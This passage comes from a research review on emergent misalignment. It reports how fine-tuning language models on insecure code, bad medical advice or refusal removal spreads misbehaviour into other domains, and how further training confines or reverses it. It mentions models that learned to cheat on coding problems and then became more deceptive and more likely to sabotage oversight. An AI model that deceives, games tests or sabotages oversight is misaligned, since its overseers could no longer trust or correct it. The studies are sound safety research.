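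The forum post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes instead that fine-tuning breaks the restraints added by earlier training, so the model goes back to how it behaved before them. A result from Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* fits this explanation. They removed refusals in narrow areas such as cybersecurity, and the models then misbehaved in other areas too.

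But the OpenAI team also used a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It answered almost any request, yet it scored only 7% on the misalignment test, and its misaligned answers came from a few narrow areas. Training on bad advice made both this version and the ordinary one broadly misaligned, to about the same degree. A loss of safety training can't explain that, although the bad advice might still have damaged what the model had learned about being a helpful assistant.

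The role of pretraining is also uncertain. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested it in an artificial world small enough for researchers to pretrain many models. Changing the share of pretraining data that showed the behavior later counted as misaligned had little effect on how broadly misalignment spread from an easy task. But the world consisted of simple symbol tasks and had no villainous characters like those in human text, so the result may not apply to models trained on such text.

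### When narrow training spreads and when it stays narrow

Similarity to the training data matters even when behavior spreads to other domains. Li and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and bad dataset on 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt's internal representation was from the center of the training data. After fine-tuning, the models tended to give less harmful answers to more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. The ratings were averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts, which probably makes the pattern look cleaner than it would be for single prompts. In the three advice datasets, closer prompts were also more open-ended and so left more room for a harmful answer, but closeness and open-endedness were not linked in the insecure-code data.

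The format of the data also had a large effect. The same team rewrote bad medical advice as code without changing its content, and rewrote insecure code as advice. Misalignment fell in every case, by 52.5% on average. They attribute this effect to how closely the training data resembles the test questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because rewriting the code as advice should then have increased misalignment.

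A narrow lesson can also spread unevenly. In the four models tested, adding a few random tokens to the end of a question produced an average spread in the ratings of 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale. A disposition that depends this much on meaningless details is too inconsistent to count as a value.

The share of bad examples matters too. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and saw misalignment appear when 25% of health answers were subtly wrong. With code, it appeared only at 75%. The toxic persona feature became more active at just 5%, when the test still showed no misalignment. Which bad examples are included also matters. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, removing a fifth of them lowered the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which ones the researchers removed.

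Some bad behavior spreads only to related behavior. Models that learned to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on the OpenAI team's main misalignment test, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Adding ordinary examples to the training data can confine a trait even more tightly, so that it appears only with a certain name or system prompt.

Training on good examples can quickly reverse the spread of misalignment. Thirty-five training steps on secure code, with four examples in each, removed nearly all the misalignment from a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misalignment, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code, so the unrelated data had suppressed the broad effect more than the original habit. Speed alone, however, is weak evidence that the change was shallow. *An Emergent Mirage*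 (2026) found that similarly fast recoveries depended largely on differences in response length. With the lengths evened out, training could make models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

Earlier training may determine whether a new bad habit stays narrow. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their beneficial-trait model on bad medical advice, along with a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The changes in score were as follows:

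| Evaluation | Without reinforcement learning | With beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but misbehavior spread much less to other domains in the model trained on beneficial traits. The comparison doesn't show that the trait training was the reason, because the other model had gone without all the standard reinforcement learning as well as the trait training.

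Less is known about how narrow training data can be and still improve behavior in other domains. The ethical advice that improved Claude's conduct with tools covered a variety of dilemmas, and OpenAI's health conversations probably covered several traits. OpenAI doesn't report a run that rewards only one trait in one domain, such as truthfulness about medicine, which would be the closest counterpart to training on insecure code.
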